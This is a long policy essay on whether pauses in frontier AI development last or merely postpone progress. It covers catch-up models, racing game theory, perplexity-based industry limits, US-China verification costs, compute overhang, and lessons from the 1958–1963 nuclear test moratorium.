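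The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making its work harder to copy. Halving the rate of diffusion extends it from 12 to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as export controls on chips might do, extends it to 13.3 months. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI have already made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are starting to fall behind as a result. The AI Futures Project says that when a country races with poor security, its rival may get each new capability almost at once. Slowing down while improving security could then give that country a larger lead once AI surpasses human ability.

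A leader can also slow down without stopping. As long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, the follower never overtakes it. In Gan's example, this takes only about 0.86 percent of the leader's computing power. But the gap then shrinks almost to nothing, leaving the leader no time to react if the follower speeds up.

### Domestic rules while a rival keeps racing

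A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world less safe. Gan simulates several rules for the leading country while the follower races at full speed, and counts a catastrophe caused by either country. A country finishes when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions. Either the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by stopping the other's development, or both go on until they finish.

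| What the leading country does | First to finish ends the danger | Both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Caps the monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Fixes computing shares (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months, research computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |

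When the follower is left out, the cap lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the restriction to older models lowers it to 68 percent. But both raise the global risk because, unlike fixed shares, they slow the leader mostly near the end. The follower then nearly catches up, and two very dangerous programmes run side by side for longer.

This challenges the AI Futures Project's preferred rule, a cap on risk. But the increase disappears if both countries continue until they finish, because catastrophe is then almost certain anyway. Gan's rules also stay in force however close the follower gets, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its cap if China accelerated and have American companies speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

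The last two rows of the table are also relevant to the project's simplest pause, which leaves no computing power for safety research. In Gan's model, such a pause loses most of the benefit.

### Rivals in 2022, 2023 and 2026

Real cases provide less evidence of how rivals respond to a delay, because nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, as the company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

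Anthropic's restraint evidently did not prevent a race. It may have postponed one by some months, if an earlier release of Claude would have caused the same excitement as ChatGPT. But OpenAI had finished training the model underlying ChatGPT in early 2022, so it did not need to copy Claude. Kevin Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that OpenAI's executives rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI sped up while Anthropic, one of its main rivals, was holding back. Anthropic hadn't announced its delay, so OpenAI could hardly have matched it.

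Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the release would affect racing among developers, according to the model's system card. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce racing, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI didn't wait the extra six months, so their prediction about the delay was never tested. The system card doesn't give the size of the effect they expected.

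Still, the forecast is relevant to the fear that a delay makes rivals speed up. A release can also make them speed up, by showing investors and competitors what is possible. According to the system card, a quiet announcement has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability, as they could with ChatGPT.

Google's releases in the autumn of 2026 don't show whether it will speed up, slow down or do nothing in response to Anthropic's training delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November. Google could have read about it in Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October, but planning, training and testing a frontier model takes much longer than the three weeks between that filing and the last release. Google was probably carrying on with its existing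 plans. OpenAI's pauses in August and September weren't responses to Anthropic's delay, because they came earlier and followed OpenAI's own security failures.

### When each side prefers to wait

Many people assume that rivals will always race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, each side is better off racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

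Carlsmith argues that AI may be different, and gives an example with two countries. One thinks the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if it alone builds superintelligence, and 60 percent if its rival does so first. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10 percent, and the resulting world order lies somewhere between what the two countries want.

If the rival country will rush, your country has good reason to rush too, since getting there first means a lower risk of extinction and a better world if people survive. RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a similar argument. If Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 percent in a rival's, stopping alone is a bad bet. But if the rival country will wait, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and more influence over the future may not be worth that added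 risk.

Whether it is too high depends on how bad a world led by the rival would be. Carlsmith doesn't put a number on this, but we can complete the example with assumed values. Suppose a world led by your own country is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a world led by the rival is worth v. The shared world is worth halfway between v and 1. Suppose also that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush. The table shows your country's expected value for two choices of v.

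| What the countries do | v = 0.5 | v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Your country rushes, the rival waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Your country waits, the rival rushes | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With v at 0.5, your country prefers to wait if the rival waits and to rush if the rival rushes. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each side is glad to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. With v at 0.05, your country would rather rush even if the rival waits, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is the risk that remains when both wait, the dividing line is

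v = q ÷ (1 − q).

If a joint delay lowers the risk to Carlsmith's 10 percent, a country whose rival waits does best to wait too, provided it values a world led by the rival at more than about 11 percent of a world it leads itself. If the delay lowers the risk only to 30 percent, that threshold rises to 43 percent. If the risk stays at 50 percent, the delay achieves nothing and the country does better to rush. Rivals' willingness to hold back therefore depends partly on how much safety research accomplishes during the delay.

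In a stag hunt, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. With v at 0.5, a country should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to wait too. A government that announces that its opponents will never slow down may therefore make them less likely to do so.

Suspicion about motives has the same effect, because a rival that sees a call for restraint as a commercial tactic is less likely to expect the caller to wait. In June 2026, when Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

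Racing could also be more dangerous than the table assumes. If both countries built superintelligence and the two risks were independent, the chance of surviving both would be 20 percent. With v at 0.5, your country would then do better to wait even if the rival rushed. But Carlsmith warns that real governments may misjudge the risks. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race whatever others do and won't want an agreement.

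### Common limits for companies

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a joint delay in which developers would promise not to exceed an agreed level of capability until they could understand and monitor AI to an agreed standard. His example was a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Altman backed the idea. Pachocki expects AI to help produce fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring improves.

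He would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, or 0.69 in this example, and lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Models with log-perplexity below 0.8 brought large advances in hacking and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems.

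Pachocki expects more such advances between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This range is an extrapolation, not the limit he proposes (Exame, *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura*, 2026).

A limit like this needs a measure that is comparable across companies, and perplexity isn't. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 125 tokens with 0.64. The total is 80 for both, so they predict the text equally well, but the second looks much closer to the limit. Measuring per character would solve this problem. Companies would also need to use the same test data, and OpenAI's figures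 come from its own private code.

Perplexity also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining, such as those from longer reasoning. Companies could also cheat by building a capable model that predicts ordinary text badly and so stays within the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that it must be possible, for example, to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They consider a simple version of the limit, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They would welcome it, but think other ways of slowing development are better and would use a perplexity limit only alongside them.

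OpenAI published its own perplexity figures as a first step, although Pachocki admitted that this shows competitors where the company stands. By 23 November, no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal. Companies may also need the government's help to reach such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging".

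Altman had suggested a joint limit years earlier, with his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Their *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023) proposed that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year, and that an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency should inspect the most powerful projects. An annual cap slows everyone continuously, whereas Pachocki's limits would let companies move at full speed until they reached a limit, then hold them there until monitoring had improved. Pachocki's version puts the delay where he expects danger, but gives no extra time to institutions that need to prepare before that point.

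### Plan A and talks with China

An agreement among American companies would leave Chinese ones free to carry on. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, addresses this by having the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power and makes its AI research public. Inspectors count the chips, audit the data centres and allow training only in places they can check.

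The AI Futures Project thinks that a slowdown in the US alone can gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. In Gan's model too, joint pauses are useful mainly because they can last longer. A 12-month pause leaves a 29 percent chance of catastrophe if only the leader pauses and 27 percent if both countries do. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken. The two countries together can pause for 24 months, which lowers the chance to 7 percent, or for 36 months, which lowers it to 2.3 percent. These figures again apply only if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If it doesn't, the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe.

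An international agreement takes longer to arrange, since two governments have to agree on details such as who the auditors are. The AI Futures Project thinks both might have to switch off most of their chips if they had to act before they had built ways to check each other. Chips kept out of AI development during a long pause would allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's AI chips.

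The US and China are a long way from anything like this. In September 2026, when President Xi visited Washington, the US set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. Axios reported that month that the two governments had also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. A hotline could warn one country about runaway agents in the other, but it doesn't delay any model or let either country check what the other is training.

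Amodei wants Washington to keep its export controls on chips while it talks to Beijing. One of his reasons for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. As thezvi points out, this objection applies to a pause that China doesn't join, and Amodei hasn't said whether he would support one that everyone joined. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would also apply to a joint pause.

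### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

Suppose the US and China both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so either could advance faster if it secretly started again. Gan calculates that the follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader if it restarted immediately, 8.6 months if it restarted after one year and 5.7 months if it restarted after two. The leader has to detect the secret programme and restart its own within that time.

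Gan then asks when both governments would still want the agreement. He has to assume what each outcome is worth to them, and he says no evidence guides these values. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both cooperate, before the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that succeeds in advancing secretly gets 3.2, and one that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. These values create a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race.

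Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a country caught cheating ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as cooperating. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work more intensively to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. The table gives the cost of monitoring in the same units as the other values, and neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

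| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

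How long the agreement can last depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. The agreement can last only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. If inspectors also check that the follower does as much safety research as the leader, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

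When rivals are more evenly matched, the leader has less time before the follower can catch up. At the start of the pause, a follower that was still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement would then be impossible at the original cost of monitoring, but could begin at half that cost. American companies that tried to police a pause among themselves would face the same problem, since they are closer to one another than the US is to China.

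Deterrence is also a weak standard, because a country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of detection succeeds 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would pay for. A government that feared for its survival would probably demand better odds or refuse to sign.

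Other assumptions in the model make cheating look more dangerous than it may be. Gan treats the follower overtaking the paused leader as decisive. But in his simulation, a leader that never noticed the cheating and restarted on schedule after a 36-month pause would still finish first, because the follower progresses slowly once it has nobody to copy. If finishing first is what counts, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

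The values Gan assumes for governments also imply much lower risks than his simulation, in which a race brings an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If the risks were as high as in the simulation, a leader that caught the follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so monitoring couldn't deter it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

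Plan A's pause would last 60 months, much longer than any of these agreements. Cheaper inspections would help, but the time to respond shrinks because computing power grows. It would stop shrinking if the two countries also agreed to stop adding AI chips. Inspectors already counting chips for Plan A could check that promise too, provided they knew about all the chips each country had.

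## When a delay is temporary and when it changes the course for good

How much time a delay ultimately adds depends on what people do during and after it. Developers may resume where they stopped or hurry to make up for lost time, and others may have done the work in the meantime.

### Five outcomes

Suppose a developer would have reached three milestones in months 6, 12 and 18, but stops work for six months at the start. The table gives invented dates for three ways the work could proceed after the pause.

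| After the pause | First milestone | Second | Third | Time between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 6 | month 12 | month 18 | 6 months |
| All later dates move equally | month 12 | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| Developer makes up two months early on | month 10 | month 16 | month 22 | 6 months |
| Later progress is compressed | month 12 | month 16 | month 20 | 4 months |

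A regulator preparing for the third milestone gains six months if all dates move equally, and four if the developer makes up two months early on. If progress is compressed, the regulator gains only two months and has four months instead of six to learn from the second milestone before the third arrives. Developers can only make up time by working faster at some stage of development, so it matters whether that stage is harmless or dangerous.

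A pause can also move the activity to another actor or into another form. A rival may reach all three milestones on the original dates, or the developer may stop training large models and get more out of small ones. A pause may also change the course, so that the third milestone comes when there are better defences, a new law or a different leader. One delay can have several of these outcomes at once.

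### Compute overhang

The usual reason to expect compressed progress after a pause is compute overhang. The supply of chips keeps growing during the pause, so developers resume with more computing power than they had when they stopped. Gan calculates how much of the lost time they make up.

In his 18-month scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. If capacity is 1 at the start, it is 2^(t/12) after t months, and the total research done by then is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.

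Now suppose the developer pauses for δ months, starting at month z. The research it forgoes, in the same units, is

C = 2^((z + δ)/12) − 2^(z/12).

The developer has to make up C before it can finish. Without a pause it finishes when 2^(t/12) reaches 2^(18/12), or 2.828. With the pause it finishes at month T, where

2^(T/12) = 2.828 + C, so T = 12 × log₂(2.828 + C).

The table works this out for a six-month pause.

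| | Pause at the start | Pause at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Research forgone (C) | 1.414 − 1 = 0.414 | 2.828 − 2 = 0.828 |
| 2.828 + C | 3.243 | 3.657 |
| Development ends | month 20.4 | month 22.4 |
| Delay at the end | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |

A rough count gives the same answer. During the early pause, the developer loses 7.2 months of research, measured at its starting capacity. It makes them up at the end, when its capacity is about three times as large, so this takes 2.4 months. During the later pause, it loses 14.3 months of research by the same measure, which take 4.4 months to make up at about 3.2 times the starting capacity. The formula also reproduces Gan's own figure of a 5.2-month delay at the end for a 12-month pause at the start.

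Better models speed up research in this scenario too. But the developer goes through the same models in the same order with or without the pause, so the speedup cancels out and only the growth in capacity affects the result.

The pauses also shorten the most dangerous stretch. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario falls in roughly the last three months, and the developer makes that same progress in 2.6 months with the early pause and 2.3 months with the later one. The later pause gives institutions 5.2 extra months before this stretch begins, but about three weeks less during it. That is a good trade for a legislature that needs time to pass a law beforehand, but less good for evaluators who can only work on each model as it appears.

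A pause can reduce overall risk even if progress is faster afterwards. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it. The weak first model adds 0.028 of hazard while the developer waits, but the developer then spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models, which reduces the hazard by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk because the model in use during the pause is already too dangerous.

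This result assumes that speeding up an advance doesn't raise its total danger, which may be wrong. Suppose again that the current model adds 0.01 of hazard a month, and that moving to the next one takes three months and adds 0.05. With 41 percent more research capacity, the move takes 2.1 months, which avoids 0.009 of hazard. But if the extra speed also makes the move 41 percent more dangerous, that adds 0.02, and the developer would have been safer at its old pace.

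### How much overhang to expect

Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the developer does. This is realistic for a short pause. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes very roughly half a year, according to Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so most chips that arrive during a six-week delay were ordered before it began. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. Many of those agreements run for years.

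A limit on computing power alone wouldn't stop AI methods from improving during a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects better training data and algorithms to keep AI advancing even if the limit is below the computing power developers commonly use today.

A delay may not create a large overhang, because developers pay for chips with revenue and investment, and a delay can reduce both. A company that can't release its best model sells less, and investors who expect more pauses may put their money elsewhere. *Who Can Say No?* describes the capital behind AI companies as a bet on speed. Companies would keep what they have already built, but further building depends on that capital, so a long pause could cut future orders.

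The size of the overhang depends heavily on how research capacity grows during the pause. The next table applies Gan's equations to a six-month pause under different assumptions about that growth.

| Growth of research capacity during the pause | Delay at the end, pause at the start | Delay at the end, pause at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |
| Half the usual rate | 4.1 months | 5.2 months |
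| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |

The delay can be longer than the pause. If capacity didn't grow during a six-month pause at the start and then grew at half its previous rate, development would end about 10.5 months late.

There is little direct evidence of how investors react to delays. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company would postpone pretraining, WPXI reported. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut 11 days earlier, so the delay didn't leave it short of money. But a share price can move for many reasons in one day, and investors' reaction to a voluntary six-week delay, during which the company keeps selling its finished models, doesn't show how they would react to a compulsory two-year delay.

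Investment should therefore matter little for a delay of weeks and more for a delay of years. Long delays also have the largest potential overhang. If the developer in Gan's scenario stopped at month 12 for two years while its capacity grew as usual, it would then complete the last six months of progress in 1.7 months. After a five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, it would need about a week. The five-year figure assumes that computing power grows a thousandfold during the pause, which is hard to imagine if nobody may use the chips to build better models.

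Governments can also prevent the rush by lifting limits gradually. After a six-month pause, the developer in Gan's example has twice as many chips. If it used 25 percent of its computing power for capability research instead of its usual 50, it would follow its original course six months late. After a year's pause, the same approach would require a share of 12.5 percent. The remaining chips could be used for customers or safety research.

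Finke imagines a similar international limit on training that rises in steps as conditions are met. He surveyed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none that states conditions under which it would end entirely, so negotiators would have to invent them. He recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. A fixed date for ending the limits altogether is riskier, because developers can prepare in advance and then all start at once.

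Lifting a pause gradually works only if someone can enforce the remaining limits after the pause, when developers have the most to gain by going faster. The limits must also account for better algorithms. If better algorithms alone had doubled the speed of research during a six-month pause, a 25 percent share would no longer hold the developer to its original pace.

### Delaying the future and altering it

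Philosophers who work on the long-term future call the last of the five outcomes a trajectory change. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), uses the term for a lasting change in how the world develops, and distinguishes it from speeding up development. Preventing human extinction is the clearest example, but a smaller change also counts if it persists.

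Toby Ord makes the distinction more exact in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height at each moment is how well things are going, and the area under it is the total value of the future. An "advancement" shifts the whole curve earlier, so that everything good and bad happens, for example, a year sooner. Other changes alter the curve itself, for instance by making it permanently higher.

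A delay in which all later dates move equally is an advancement in reverse. If v is the height of the curve and the whole of progress is delayed by a short time a, then

- value lost ≈ a × (v at the end − v now), if humanity's end comes on the same date as before;
- value gained ≈ a × (v now), if the end is delayed as well.

If a pause delays AI progress by a year but humanity still ends on the same date, people spend an extra year at today's standard of living and miss the last and presumably best year. If the pause also delays the end by a year, they get the extra year and miss nothing. For example, if AI were certain to destroy humanity in 2035 and a pause only moved this to 2036, everyone alive would gain a year.

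In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists the objection that slowing AI is futile because people would probably just die a few years later. She suspects that such arguments come from a bad mental habit of treating a delay that can't last forever as no delay at all. On Ord's accounting, delaying the catastrophe by a year is worthwhile, but its value is tiny compared with lowering the chance that the catastrophe ever happens, which would add all the years that humanity would otherwise lose.

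If every model arrives six months late, the world stays six months behind where it would have been, but the same things happen in the same order, so this is not a trajectory change. The delay can still have permanent effects on individuals. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Medicine has long since caught up, but too late for the people who died of infections in the meantime.

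### How a short delay can have lasting effects

The simplest way for a delay to change the course for good is to prevent something that people can't undo. If safety research during a delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20 to 18 percent, then in two cases out of a hundred humanity survives when it otherwise wouldn't have. In the other 98, the delay only shifts some dates. The delay has this lasting effect only if it lowers the risk rather than postponing it.

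A delay can also give people time to develop protections before a dangerous technology arrives. Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in 2002. He argued that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up the ones that protect against them, because the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than the dates. For AI, this could mean having tools that repair vulnerable software before models that can be used to attack it are widely available. Grace counts moving people and money from dangerous AI research to safer research as one way of slowing AI down.

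The delay has to be long enough for the defences to be ready before the model. Suppose Gan's final model is due in month 18 and the hospitals' new defences in month 22. A six-month pause at the start delays the model only until month 20.4, so it still comes first. The same pause at month 12 delays it until month 22.4, about 12 days after the defences are ready. If the defences depend on the new model, the pause delays them too, and the model still comes first. Restricting access to a finished model is then the better measure, because defenders can use it before attackers can.

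A delay may also leave behind a rule or an institution. The pause in recombinant DNA research ended within months, but the guidelines it produced continued. Grace gives human cloning as an example of a lasting norm. Countries hardly pursue it, although they have no explicit agreement not to. The monitoring that OpenAI expanded during its pauses may outlast them, but only if the company keeps it when competitors get ahead.

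Finally, a delay can decide who first reaches a capability that settles the competition. In Gan's simulation, the follower that cheats during a long pause gains only a temporary lead. The delay changes little in the end unless the follower can do something decisive with that lead. If it can cripple the leader's programme, for example, the result may be permanent.

### When the lasting effect is bad

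Carlsmith supports building the means to slow AI down, but he worries that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development. A body that can stop any large training run in the world has to watch every large data centre and control who may use it. Those powers would be useful for other purposes, and whoever held them might not give them up when the pause ended. He thinks the problem is smaller when a single company slows down, because nobody has to enforce a slowdown on other companies.

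He also fears that countries that hold back might unwisely cede ground to authoritarian regimes. Companies within a country can face a similar risk. If the most careful company delays and loses its best customers and researchers to a less careful one, people who take safety less seriously may build the next generation of models. The careful company would also have less influence over rules and industry habits, and it might not regain that influence when it resumed work.

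A badly judged delay could also make later ones harder. Carlsmith mentions backlash and polarisation with no gain in safety. If a government imposed a pause that put people out of work and nothing visibly went wrong afterwards, opponents could cite the episode for years. He adds that even if the models themselves are safe, an overhang can harm a society that hasn't adapted to the accumulated progress.

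Precautions can also last much longer than the reasons for them. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows whether trials would have produced a working vaccine, but the length of the ban shows why people who want an open-ended pause in AI need to explain who would end it and on what evidence.

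### Nuclear testing, 1958–1963

Governments have tried both a temporary halt and a lasting ban on nuclear tests. In November 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva. Each had only made its own promise to stop. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States no longer considered itself bound, although it would give notice before testing again. France had made no such promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

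The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear tests, and tested a bomb on 1 September. Two months later it exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. A test series that large must have taken months to prepare, and Finke worries that AI developers who expect a limit to expire will similarly prepare while it is in force. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet Union, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

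The nuclear powers carried out nearly 180 tests in 1962, more than in any other year. It is hard to say whether they made up for all the tests they missed during the moratorium, because the answer depends on the baseline. They carried out about 250 tests from 1959 to 1962. That is more than the 220 they would have carried out at the 1957 rate of about 55 a year, but well below the 460 they would have carried out at the 1958 rate of about 115 a year. The 1958 rate is probably too high a baseline, because governments hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began. On either baseline, the halt postponed many tests and then led to a burst of them.

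In August 1963 the same three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which has no end date and prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A country can withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it has to give three months' notice, whereas in 1961 the world had about a day's notice. Finke recommends a similar clause for AI with four months' notice, because companies have built some of the largest data centres in that time.

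The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty permanently reduced radioactive fallout, but it mostly moved weapons testing underground. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but the countries responsible for most of the fallout stopped atmospheric testing. They kept developing weapons through underground tests, and governments didn't sign a ban on those until 1996. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests have taken place since the 1963 treaty.

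Underground nuclear tests stayed legal largely because they were hard to detect. Instruments abroad could pick up an explosion in the atmosphere, but often couldn't tell a small underground one from an earthquake. Checking required a visit to the site, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many visits to allow. They didn't let inspectors onto each other's missile sites until 1987, as *Who Can Say No?* recalls. Limits on AI could also leave out what is hard to detect. If inspectors can count the chips in a large training run but can't see research on algorithms or training split among small sites, developers have a reason to shift toward those methods.

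Although it collapsed, the nuclear testing moratorium may have contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty. Diplomats spent the moratorium years working on how to verify a ban, and their successors took up the same questions in 1963. But the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also frightened the American and Soviet governments, and nobody can say whether they would have signed the treaty without that crisis.

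### Telling the outcomes apart

The first model after a pause is late in most of these outcomes, so no single model's release date is enough to tell them apart. The table lists what to look for later.

| Outcome | Signs |
|---|---|
| All later dates move equally | Several later models are late by the same amount, and developers resume with the research computing power they had planned for that stage |
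| Lost time is partly made up | Later models are less late than the first, and the usual intervals between models return before the dangerous ones arrive |
| Later progress is compressed | Intervals between dangerous models get shorter, and the first training run after the pause is larger than planned |
| Activity moves elsewhere | Another actor reaches the milestone on the old date, or staff, chips and money move into work the rules don't cover |
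| The course changes | A safeguard, law or new ranking of developers persists after the pause, when people are free to undo it |

Some of these signs have other explanations. METR found that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, so shorter intervals in 2027 would not by themselves show an overhang. Comparing Anthropic with developers that didn't delay would help. If they all speed up, the cause is probably something they share, such as AI's help with research. The comparison could still mislead if the other developers slowed down because they had less to copy from Anthropic.

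The size of Anthropic's January run would be an early sign of whether its delay is temporary. If the run uses the same computing power and methods as the one planned for November, the company has moved the work back six weeks. If it is larger, Anthropic may be making up for lost time or building a more capable model than it had planned, though only someone who has seen the original plan could tell which.

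Lasting changes take longer to recognise. By the end of 2027 it should be clear whether the staff Anthropic moved to safety work are still doing it, and whether the company has kept its 14-day wait. If the delay prevented a catastrophe, there would be no such record of it. The best evidence would be indirect, such as a serious fault that researchers found during the six weeks and that would have been built into the model in the original run.
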